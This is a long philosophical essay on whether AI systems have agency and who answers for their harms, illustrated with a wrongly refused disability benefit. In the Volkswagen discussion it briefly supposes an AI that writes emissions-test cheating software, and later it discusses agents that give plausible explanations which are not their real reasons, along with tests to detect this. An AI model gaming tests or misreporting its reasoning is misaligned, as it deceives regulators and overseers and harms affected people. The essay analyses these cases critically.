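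Poudyal counted 166 expressions of obligation, such as "must" or "accountable for". Of these, 33 named nobody in particular and only two placed the obligation on the companies that provide or develop the systems. Poudyal worked alone and used only titles and abstracts, so the full articles may assign duties more clearly. But someone who relied on that literature to draft the benefits agency's rules could easily leave out the vendor.

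### Accounts that bring people back in

Some philosophers include the people around a machine in their accounts of its agency. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, starts from Barandiaran's definition of an agent as something that acts according to a goal or norm, and asks whose goal it is. Biology can explain an animal's goals, such as survival, but an AI system's goals come from the people who research, design and approve it. Any subgoals the system sets for itself serve those people's goals. Popa concludes that an AI system can have a minimal agency that depends on human agents, but cannot be morally responsible.

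Popa's main example is software that monitors a person's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. The workings of the software cannot fully explain why it errs in that direction, which makes sense only once we know that its designers wanted people to seek help. If the software wrongly classifies a user as recovering and he falls ill again, the responsibility may lie with the designers and programmers, with the clinicians who thought the software suitable for him, or with the institutions that approved it. Popa adds that people must consider values other than the system's goal. For example, a toy robot that injures a child while running around a flat to entertain her has done what its makers intended but has broken a norm of safety.

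A practical advantage of this approach is that people can understand the goals behind a machine-learning system if its developers are open about them, even if nobody can reconstruct why it ranked one record above another. In the benefits office, Popa's approach would direct attention to the cutoff of 50 and the target of twenty claims a day, which somebody chose. It is less helpful with the missing letter, since losing it was nobody's goal, and Popa agrees that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control.

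Dung allows for systems that develop goals their designers never intended, but Popa would class such goals as subgoals. That classification fits a system that finds its own route through an archive, but it is harder to defend if the new goal conflicts with the designer's purpose.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, treat agency as shared between people and machines. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which American regulators discovered in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the software had causal agency, because the fraud could not have happened without it, while the managers and engineers had intentional agency. They attribute the fraud to the "triadic agency" of a user who wants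 to achieve something, a designer who takes on the task, and the artefact the designer makes, but they hold only the humans responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI system and tells it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive. The AI writes much the same cheating software. The case was futuristic in 2018, but coding agents such as Claude Code now write software from a stated goal. Johnson and Verdicchio would first ask what the managers were thinking when they delegated the task. They would then examine an earlier triad, in which the managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it. Those engineers may have been negligent if they never asked whether anyone would use it for work with legal requirements.

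Johnson and Verdicchio use "user" to mean whoever commissions the artefact, who may not be the person operating it. In the benefits case, the agency is the user, the vendor is the designer and the tool is the artefact. The caseworker is outside the triad, even though she judged the claim. The triad is also the same in the north and south offices. It helps to establish who should answer for the tool, but not for a particular judgment that someone made with it.

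A third approach, which measures agency by impact, does distinguish the two offices. The sociologist Bruno Latour counts anything as an agent if it detectably changes what another agent does. If the degree of agency depends on the degree of impact, the tool has more agency in the south office, where it changes more decisions, and the caseworkers there have less than those in the north.

Impact on an outcome is a poor guide to who must answer for it. Suppose a manager throws a die to choose between two job applicants. If impact is what makes something an agent, the die counts as one because it determines who gets the job, and the manager has given up her own influence over the result. The rejected applicant would still demand an explanation from her. She would have to explain why she let the die decide, and a caseworker who lets the score decide may be in a similar position.

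### Does responsibility shift as systems gain agency?

Chan and colleagues expected systems to become more agentic and tried to anticipate the harms. Besides directness of impact, they look at goal-directedness, long-term planning and "underspecification", the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. In their comparison, someone using a search engine chooses which papers matter, while someone using a more agentic system that compiles a whole literature review does not need to choose them and may not be able to. The caseworker was in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the retrieval step had already chosen the records in her summary.

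Chan and colleagues write that calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They use the word to counter the belief, which they find in an earlier paper by Johnson and Verdicchio, that developers fully control what their systems do. They also worry that people who think machine agency is impossible will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency. They answer the objection that such talk distracts from human responsibility by arguing that people can be responsible for agents who act on their behalf. For example, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone.

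The hiring comparison supports a narrower claim than it may seem to, because an employer who hires negligently is at fault for its own carelessness in choosing the employee. By analogy, the benefits agency would be at fault if it bought the tool without testing it on its own archive, but not for every mistake the tool makes. The claim that developers lack full control is also in some tension with the claim that responsibility stays where it was, because blame usually requires control. A developer who could not have foreseen what a system would do may be less to blame for it.

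The two claims are consistent if responsibility can shift between people without shifting to the machine. When a tool selects the records instead of the caseworker, she controls less of the work, and the people who chose the tool, configured it and set her targets bear more responsibility. Poudyal recommends that policies assign responsibility according to control. Chan and colleagues likewise call for attention to economic incentives and company culture as well as individual developers.

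In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that it makes no sense to speak of a system's agency increasing. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they describe agency as a status people attribute to one another, which varies with the observer and the setting and is closely tied to who can be held accountable. They mention a study in which some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others did not. They also warn that companies have an incentive to present their models as agents, because blame may then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the companies.

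Companies' incentive to escape blame by calling a system an "agent" does not show that they have done so, but it is a good reason to use the word carefully. Timaite and Castelle's argument goes too far as an objection to agency profiles, because whether a system has permission to stop a payment does not depend on who is looking at it. Their argument is stronger when applied to accountability, since inspecting the software cannot show whether a claimant may question the caseworker or whether the caseworker's manager must reply.

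### How far profiles can help

Dung could fairly say that he was answering a different question. Besides comparative research, he suggests that his account could help ethicists clarify whether some form of agency could give a machine moral status, meaning that it would matter morally for its own sake, and identify which AI systems might threaten humanity by seeking power. An account can do both without explaining who should answer for a refused benefit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a weaker case for leaving this out, because they wrote with regulators in mind and oversight depends on people having the authority and time to do it.

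A better defence is that profiles provide evidence about control and foresight, and so about blame. If the benefits agency bought a tool-using agent that could stop payments, managers could learn from its efficacy score that a mistake could take effect before any caseworker saw it. Managers who had read the profile and arranged no checks could hardly claim afterwards that they did not know about this risk.

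A profile of the tool the agency actually has would have given a partial warning. A score of zero for planning means the tool follows fixed steps, so the vendor and the agency could have foreseen that it would not work out how to find a misfiled record. But to foresee this failure, someone also had to know about the old claim numbers in the agency's archive, which no description of the tool would have included.

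Profiles are a weaker guide to control. Dung argues that a system with low efficacy is less dangerous because people who notice it acting against their interests can stop helping it. Caseworkers in the north office might well notice, since they read the files, but those in the south office would see a tidy summary and sign it. Dung accepts that a system without efficacy could still cause great harm if people misused it or if it deceived them, but the man with epilepsy lost his benefit without any misuse or deception.

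A profile also affects only what its readers could have known. If the vendor sent one to the agency's purchasing department and nobody passed it on, the agency would find it harder to claim ignorance, but the caseworker could still claim it as credibly as before.

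## Could the machine itself be responsible or blamed?

The man with epilepsy can ask the vendor, the agency and the caseworker to account for the refusal. Some philosophers argue that a machine could in principle be held to account too. The answer depends on which sense of responsibility they mean, and one well-known proposal uses "accountable" in its own sense.

### Being the source of a harm

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that an agent is morally accountable for some good or evil if the agent is its source. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. A machine can therefore be accountable without being responsible. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality".

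On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and modifies its behaviour through experience. The caseworker's system meets only the first condition. It starts when she opens a claim and repeats the same steps no matter how many letters it misses, so it isn't an agent in their sense, even though its retrieval step contributed to the refusal.

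Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders's notion is still useful because it lets an engineer trace the missing letter to the retrieval step without deciding whether software has a mind. But accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires more than this diagnosis. It also requires someone who can explain the refusal to a forum and face consequences.

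### Whose values does a machine express?

The obvious objection to attributing an act to a machine, in Watson's sense, is that the values it expresses belong to the people who built it. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman defended a version of this objection in 2014. Tollon sets out and criticises their argument in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*. They allow that an artefact can contribute causally to what people do, as a search engine does, or act on someone's behalf, as a trading program does when it replaces a stockbroker. They also allow that an artefact can be autonomous in the engineering sense of working without human control, but they reserve moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how to act, for human beings. A traffic light does the same job as an officer directing traffic, but they do not think the two are morally alike.

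Tollon accepts the first two kinds of agency but objects to both uses of "autonomy". He argues that developers prepare a system, run it, and go back to preparing it when it fails, so there is no clear stage at which it works independently of them. The moral sense assumes a disputed theory of free will, which holds that nobody chooses freely if earlier events determined the choice. Tollon would rather separate autonomy from responsibility. He imagines a drone that flies autonomously from take-off but kills civilians because a human programmed the wrong location.

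The drone example shows that working without human control is not enough for responsibility, but not what else is needed. Johnson could also drop the disputed theory and keep most of her objection. Fischer and Ravizza require only that an act come from a process that is the agent's own and responds to reasons, so she could argue that a process designed by a company is not the machine's own.

The fact that people make AI systems doesn't settle whether those systems can be responsible for what they do. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) points out that parents do much to make people who they are, yet adults answer for their own conduct. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives a better reason for doubt. It says that a fully autonomous agent can examine and revise the values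 it started with, whereas current AI systems resemble people whose upbringing was so oppressive that they never could.

Véliz gives the example of algorithms that advertise poor-quality colleges to people in poor districts who have clicked on ads for payday loans. These algorithms can't decide that the work is wrong and quit. A chatbot of 2026 might well refuse to write the advertisement, but if its developer trained it to refuse such requests, the refusal expresses the developer's values as much as compliance would have. Better evidence that a machine could be responsible would be a system that gave up a value its developers had trained into it, for a reason they had not supplied. The score of 31 is an easier case, because it reflects what the vendor chose to count.

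### Giving reasons on demand

List takes a more hopeful view of machines than Véliz does. He thinks it is appropriate to hold an entity responsible if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls its choice. He argues that some companies meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge what they do by offering reasons. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such entities "conversable". List sees no obstacle in principle to conversable software, though in 2021 he did not claim that any existed. Véliz wrote in the same year that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently.

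The systems of 2026 make her claim harder to defend. Suppose the agency replaces the caseworker's tool with an agent built on a language model. The agent recommends refusing the man and, when the caseworker asks why, replies that his seizures are under control. She mentions his old claim number, and the agent searches again, finds the neurologist's letter and withdraws its recommendation, much as a good colleague would.

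Véliz anticipated an objection of this kind, that a machine that behaves like a moral agent is one. She replies that such a machine would be following proxies for moral reasons, and that proxies eventually fail. A program told never to make people cry would wrongly rule out vaccinating children. Programmers could add an exception, but the program would eventually meet a case nobody had foreseen. This reply becomes weaker as systems handle more unforeseen cases. Her other claim, that a consideration is a reason only for someone to whom it matters, does not depend on how well a system performs.

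Even someone who rejects that claim faces a difficulty. The agent's reply counts as an answer by Hubbs's standard, because it purports to justify the recommendation. But the claimant wants to know the grounds on which he was refused. The agent may have composed a plausible defence from some details in his file when other details produced the recommendation. This could easily happen with the older tool if the vendor added a language model to explain scores that a separate component had calculated.

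Investigators could test whether the reason the agent gave actually led to its recommendation. They could run the claim a hundred times after changing the note about controlled seizures to report weekly attacks. If the agent still recommended refusal almost every time, the refusal did not depend on the note. The note might still have played a part, because two facts in the file could each have been enough for a refusal, so investigators would also have to change facts in combination. They could then change something the agent had not mentioned, such as the man's former job. If that changed the recommendation, the agent's explanation was at best incomplete.

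They could use a similar test for how the agent revises its views. Suppose it changes its view after 45 out of 50 sound objections, but also after 44 out of 50 in which the caseworker merely says she disagrees. It would then be responding to disagreement almost regardless of how good her reasons are.

A record of the agent's work would help too. List describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously log a robot's sensor data and internal states, like a flight recorder. A comparable log in the benefits office would have shown that the system never opened the neurologist's letter. If the system had opened the letter, the log would have been less informative, since a record of opening a document does not show how much weight the system gave it.

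An agent that passed these tests would give the agency good evidence of why it recommended refusal. That is valuable, and people often fail to provide it because they too give reasons other than the ones they acted on. But answering for a judgment also means standing by it. If the caseworker tells the tribunal that weekly seizures qualify a claimant, her manager can expect her to apply that reasoning to the next file and can confront her if she doesn't. An agent with no memory of earlier claims has no such commitment. The vendor could give it a memory and test whether it follows its earlier reasons, so this obstacle may be temporary. Smith's account also requires the agent to have a judgment of its own to stand by, and whether it does is as unsettled as its place on Dung's scale of intentionality.

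### Blame without anyone to feel it

Blame raises the question of consciousness more directly. Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and tell right from wrong, and that both capacities seem to presuppose consciousness. He says praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame.

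Véliz argues for a similar conclusion with the "moral zombie", a creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Suppose someone asks it to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the person's pain was its reason for moving, since it has no idea what pain is. She adds that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument against autonomous weapons had already relied on the claim that machines can't be punished. His *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) rejects the project of building ethics into machines as a misunderstanding of ethics.

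Companies are a problem for this argument, because courts fine them and regulators withdraw their licences even though they feel nothing either. Véliz could reply that a fine works because people own and run the company. List considers a similar worry, that a company responds to reasons only because its members do, and answers that what counts is how the company as a whole behaves, however its organisation produces that behaviour. His answer is less convincing for punishment. A fine gives a company's managers a motive to change how it operates, but if a court fined the benefits system, the agency or the vendor would pay and the software would run as before. List himself notes that companies consist of people, while people are usually only the makers and operators of machines.

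Formosa and colleagues consider what would follow if a machine could deliberate morally without being conscious. Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being that others owe moral duties. But a moral patient need not be an agent. A bear that steals food from campers does no moral wrong, but the campers would wrong the bear if they tortured it for fun. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a future AI system might have duties to others but be owed none, because being a moral patient seems to require consciousness. Floridi and Sanders had dismissed such a being as unrealistic, and Formosa and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

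If such systems did exist, blaming them would be too easy. A caseworker whose manager blames her unfairly can protest, and her colleagues have reason to defend her, but nobody would have reason to defend the software for its own sake. Véliz fears that the people who designed and commissioned a system would escape notice and become more reckless, and that would harm the benefits claimant.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more willing to extend these practices, and argues that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. In a later paper, Tigard says he draws on two competing views. The first is that responsibility depends on facts about the agent, and the second is that it depends on how people react to the agent in a particular context, so that the practice of holding someone responsible comes first. On the second view, a caseworker who tells the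 software that it should have looked under the old number, and sees it search properly from then on, may be doing something that resembles holding a person responsible.

The resemblance is limited. Correcting the software is worthwhile if it improves later searches, whether or not the software was at fault. Responsibility also can't consist only of the practice of holding things responsible. List observes that needing someone to hold responsible for a hurricane's damage does not make the hurricane responsible. Being angry with it would not make it responsible either.

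### Would legal duties help the claimant?

Lawyers can give an entity duties without settling any of this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers when it is useful, and can divide up to suit the case. For example, a system might be open to sanctions without having a vote. It would need an "address", a stable identity through which others could find it and impose consequences.

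Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claimants. Leibo and colleagues want something similar for AI agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after the person who set it up has died. For agents whose owners are known, they suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings.

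Suppose the benefits system had a legal duty to search all of a claimant's records and a fund of £50,000 to pay for breaches. The man could claim from the fund without proving which person had been careless. That would help him, since responsibility for the missing letter is spread over several people. But the Roman fund also capped what the owner had to pay. If the same fault had cost 200 claimants £1,000 each, they would be owed £200,000, and the fund could pay each of them only £250. They would do better if the agency were liable for the whole amount.

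The law could hold the agency liable without creating a new kind of person. List discusses strict liability, under which the owner or operator of a system pays for the harm the system causes even if nobody was negligent. This would also address Leibo and colleagues' worry that owners might escape liability by saying they could not foresee what their system did. "Arresting" the software, as a court arrests a ship, would help the claimant even less, because it would delay every other claim in the office. He also needs someone to restore his benefit, explain the refusal and search for similar cases, and only the agency has the authority to do all three.

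In 2017 the European Parliament proposed exploring "electronic person" status for robots, and critics suspected manufacturers of trying to avoid responsibility. List replies that legal personhood for machines would not excuse the people behind them, just as a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors. That is right in principle, but the fund shows that the details of a scheme could still leave claimants with less.

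### Systems that only assist

List's case for machine responsibility applies to systems that make high-stakes decisions with some independence. He says weaker systems may be best viewed as "advanced tools". When either kind is involved in a harm, he would look for people who operated the system knowingly and willingly, authorised its use, or designed it. The caseworker operated the benefits system willingly but did not know about its blind spot. The agency authorised the system's use, and the vendor designed it.

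He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives accept it in full. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, finds the demand for moral machines too onerous, and argues that transfers of liability work only by applying existing norms about group responsibility. The benefits case supports this second point, because the agency and the vendor are both organisations, and courts already know how to treat those.

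Véliz would call the benefits system a tool however autonomous it was, and would place responsibility with the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it. Her argument doesn't include a way to divide that responsibility among them. On Tigard's approach, the caseworker could perhaps criticise the system as well as correct it, but she would still have to explain why she accepted its output.

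List's division between tools and decision-makers is hard to apply to the south office, where caseworkers almost always follow the score. The software there has no permission to refuse anyone, so a regulator who looked only at its permissions would class it as a tool, outside List's rule, even if it was in effect making the decisions.

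## Can it happen that no one is responsible?

The software in the benefits office cannot be held accountable for the missing letter, and each person involved lacked some of the relevant knowledge or control. So perhaps nobody is responsible for the refusal. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make such cases more common, and his title became the usual name for the problem.

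### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, which gives the user control over it. If a man burns down his house with a candle that behaved as candles do, he is responsible, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, loses it in a hole. Society then absorbs the cost.

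Now suppose the rover learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias also describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers have to let it make mistakes. They may be able to prove that its average waiting time will approach the best possible, but not what it will do on a particular morning.

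His argument can be set out in seven steps, of which 4 and 7 are conclusions:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Some learning machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. The machines are not responsible for this behaviour either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.
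5. People cannot realistically stop using them.
6. Harm for which nobody is responsible is a serious problem for morality and law.
7. So moral practice and law must find a way to deal with it.

Matthias seems to take premise 3 for granted. His case for premise 2 depends on a strict idea of prediction. He dismisses statistics, such as a finding that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because they don't guarantee how a particular lift will perform. But people often answer for risks they know only as statistics, as a driver does who speeds past a school without knowing which child he will hit, if any. If the benefits agency knew that its tool omitted a record from three in every hundred summaries, it would know enough to answer for refusals it issued without a further check.

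The caseworker's tool doesn't fit the argument anyway, because it follows fixed steps and doesn't learn. A language model whose parameters don't change during use doesn't learn from that use either, but its makers still cannot tell from the parameters what it will do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the designers responsible, because they built the weapon to act autonomously. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, whose orders did not settle whom it would attack. He rules out the weapon because nobody can punish it. He also holds that armies may use a means of war only if someone can be held responsible for the unjust killings it causes, and concludes that they should not use such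 weapons. In effect he rejects premise 5 for weapons. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unacceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis and traffic control, but an army could decline to deploy a particular weapon.

### Four kinds of gap

"Nobody is responsible" can mean several things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only a gap in culpability, and add three others. Their concept of moral accountability is close to answerability, and they take their definition of public accountability from Bovens.

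| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a fair excuse for the missing letter |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The caseworker cannot say why the man scored 31 |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The vendor keeps its scoring rule secret, so the agency cannot explain it to the tribunal |
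| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody thinks that checking the archive is their job |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a large bureaucracy can produce all four responsibility gaps without machine learning. They trace the gap in public accountability partly to discretion moving from officials who meet claimants to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

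One gap can also exist without the others. The tribunal might get a full explanation from the agency even though nobody there deserves blame. Or the caseworker might deserve blame for ignoring a warning on her screen while the agency still could not explain the score. Someone who claims that nobody is responsible for the refusal therefore has to say which kind of responsibility is missing, and it is unlikely that all four are.

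### Replies to the argument

Johannes Himmelreich disputes premise 2, on control, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict unwarranted harm, contrary to what the argument for a gap assumes, and that a superior can be responsible because she is in command. The manager in the benefits office is in a comparable position. She cannot tell which refusals will be wrong, but she could lower the target of twenty claims a day, which would probably reduce the number of wrong refusals. This reply addresses control better than knowledge, because a manager with no reason to suspect the tool would still have an excuse until the first few appeals succeeded. The law also covers people who act through others. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could fill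 the gap for weapons.

Premise 1 is harder to attack, because the control and knowledge it requires are the two traditional conditions for blame. But Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap* (2024) that these conditions are a distraction in the debate about AI. Cognitive science suggests that people also have limited insight into their own actions and limited control over them. A caseworker may not notice that she reads files less carefully late in the day, yet her colleagues still hold her responsible for her mistakes. Vallor and Vierkant favour theories on which people hold one another responsible in order to become better agents. They worry about a gap in vulnerability, since a person has something at stake when others confront her and an AI system does not. Their argument shows that the difficulty is older than AI, though they accept that AI can make opacity and weak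 control worse.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether a person could close one simply by declaring that she takes responsibility, as she can give permission by consenting. He rejects a proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their weapons do. But he thinks a person can make herself answerable, even after the harm. In the benefits case, the head of the agency could tell the claimant, "I will answer for this." She would then owe him an explanation, though she would be no more at fault than before. Premise 1 would therefore be true of blame but false of answerability. The weakness of this approach is that a gap stays open if nobody volunteers.

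In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should volunteer to take responsibility for harm done by the systems they build, even when they are not to blame for it, because they are "morally entangled" with those systems. Similarly, a parent may owe an apology when their child breaks a neighbour's window. This kind of responsibility also lacks the control that premise 1 requires. It fits the vendor's engineers, who could explain and repair the retrieval step but cannot restore the man's benefit.

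In a later article, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects step 4 outright. He argues that harm caused by AI usually leaves many people responsible, and that the real difficulty is how to deal with so many. Baum and colleagues support him with their point that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. In the benefits case, the vendor, the agency, the manager and the caseworker all have something to answer for, which looks more like abundance than a gap. The case looks more like a gap, though, if we ask who deserves serious blame.

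Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities. This view challenges premise 3, which excludes machines, but it helps the claimant only if holding the software responsible would get him an explanation or his money.

Other critics accept that gaps occur but deny premise 6, that they are a serious problem. Peter Königs asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) what would be bad about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept AI systems on similar terms if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that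 this comes close to assuming what it has to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care in building a bridge involves, but lawyers are still debating what it means for AI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give two fairly practical answers to Königs's question. People who can systematically avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Strict liability would solve the compensation problem and much of the incentive problem. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, raises a problem that money doesn't solve. People who have been harmed look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If a robot did the harm, they may not find one, and Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than the ones earlier writers discussed. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues in reply that we shouldn't trust the retributive intuitions behind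 the gap. Even if that argument succeeds, people will still have these intuitions. A claimant who wants someone punished may pick the caseworker because her name is on the letter, which would be unfair to her whether or not retribution is ever justified.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that gaps are unavoidable in some groups of people and AI systems. They give each member of the group, human or machine, a share of responsibility *r*ᵢ for each type of outcome, and impose four axioms:

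1. **Attributability:** *r*ᵢ is above zero only if member *i*'s action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability Bound:** *r*ᵢ ≤ *f*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what member *i* knew and did.
3. **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and machines influence one another in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each machine from 0 to 1 on how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and on how independent its beliefs are of hers. They multiply the two scores, and Λ is the lowest product among the machines in such loops. They then argue that for some outcomes produced by a loop, no member's *f*ᵢ can exceed 1 − Λ, and that nobody outside the loop affected these outcomes. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their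 shares can add up to at most

*n*(1 − Λ).

Completeness requires a total of 1, so no allocation satisfies the axioms if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a group of traders and trading programs has a smallest loop of three members and a Λ of 0.621. The members' shares can then add up to 3 × (1 − 0.621), or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. Audits do not help unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real organisations.

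A critic who agrees with Baum and colleagues would drop Completeness because it treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version, in which the shares add up to less than 1, and show that an impossibility remains at a higher threshold. But the critic objects to requiring any particular total. Joint and several liability, one of the legal doctrines Tibebu and Shemtaga cite in support, can make each of three defendants liable for the whole of a loss, in which case their shares would add up to 3.

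The Foreseeability Bound is the more serious problem. Suppose a man driving alone takes a corner too fast, with a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hits one. Under Completeness he bears all the responsibility, but the bound limits his share to 0.01. The axioms therefore conflict even with one person, no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold by assuming that the contributors' *f*ᵢ add up to at least 1, but the driver's is only 0.01. The bound conflates how likely a harm was with how responsible someone is for risking it, and this proof of the theorem fails without the bound.

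The theorem would not apply to the caseworker's tool in any case, because she reviews its output but it does not respond to her, so they do not form a loop. An agent that searched again when she mentioned an old claim number would form a loop of two with her, with a threshold of 0.5. But she would find the neurologist's letter through that exchange, so a loop can also make it easier for her to answer for the decision.

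### Gap and diffusion with three deciders

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a simpler model without shares. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier agents did. If the outcome is bad, agent *i* is responsible when she had an action that would have guaranteed a good outcome *G* whatever the later agents did. In symbols, given the earlier actions,

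∃*x*ᵢ ∀*x*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*x*ₙ *G*.

This makes precise the idea that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. A mechanism has a gap if some bad outcome leaves no agent responsible, and it has diffusion if some bad outcome leaves two or more responsible. Jiang and Naumov count diffusion as a defect because each person can blame the others.

In their example with three deciders, a dance team's members, Ann, Bob and Charles, each choose a red, white or blue costume. The team is disqualified unless Ann's costume matches Bob's or Charles's.

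| Order of choice | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | Neither |

Changing the order in which people choose can leave exactly one person responsible. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, neither man can guarantee a match, but she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if she matches neither.

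Requiring a second signature can leave no one responsible, even though it looks like a safeguard. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support him. If the board votes first and refuses, the governor cannot save him. But the board could not have guaranteed his life either, since the governor might have refused. By this definition neither is responsible, and reversing the order does not help. The same can happen in the south benefits office, where a caseworker needs her manager's approval to overrule the score. If the caseworker signs the refusal, the manager has nothing to approve, and the caseworker could not have guaranteed a different result, so neither is responsible.

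That verdict is too lenient on the caseworker, who could at least have asked her manager. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which someone is responsible if her action guaranteed the bad outcome. By this definition, the board that refused clemency and the south caseworker are both responsible.

Checking a large organisation for gaps is difficult. Twenty people who each make one yes-or-no choice can produce just over a million (2²⁰) combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is one level higher in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty than checking for diffusion. But checking that a mechanism has neither gaps nor diffusion is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

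### What a signature changes

The same definition can be applied to the man with epilepsy, with the agency, the vendor and the caseworker acting in that order. Suppose the north office's rules apply, so that the caseworker can grant the claim herself. Suppose also that the tool would have found the letter only if the agency had told the vendor about the old claim numbers and the vendor had then changed the search. The only other way to find it was for the caseworker to search by hand. If *a*, *v* and *c* stand for these three actions, and a claimant whose letter is found gets his benefit, the outcome is good when

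(*a* and *v*) or *c*.

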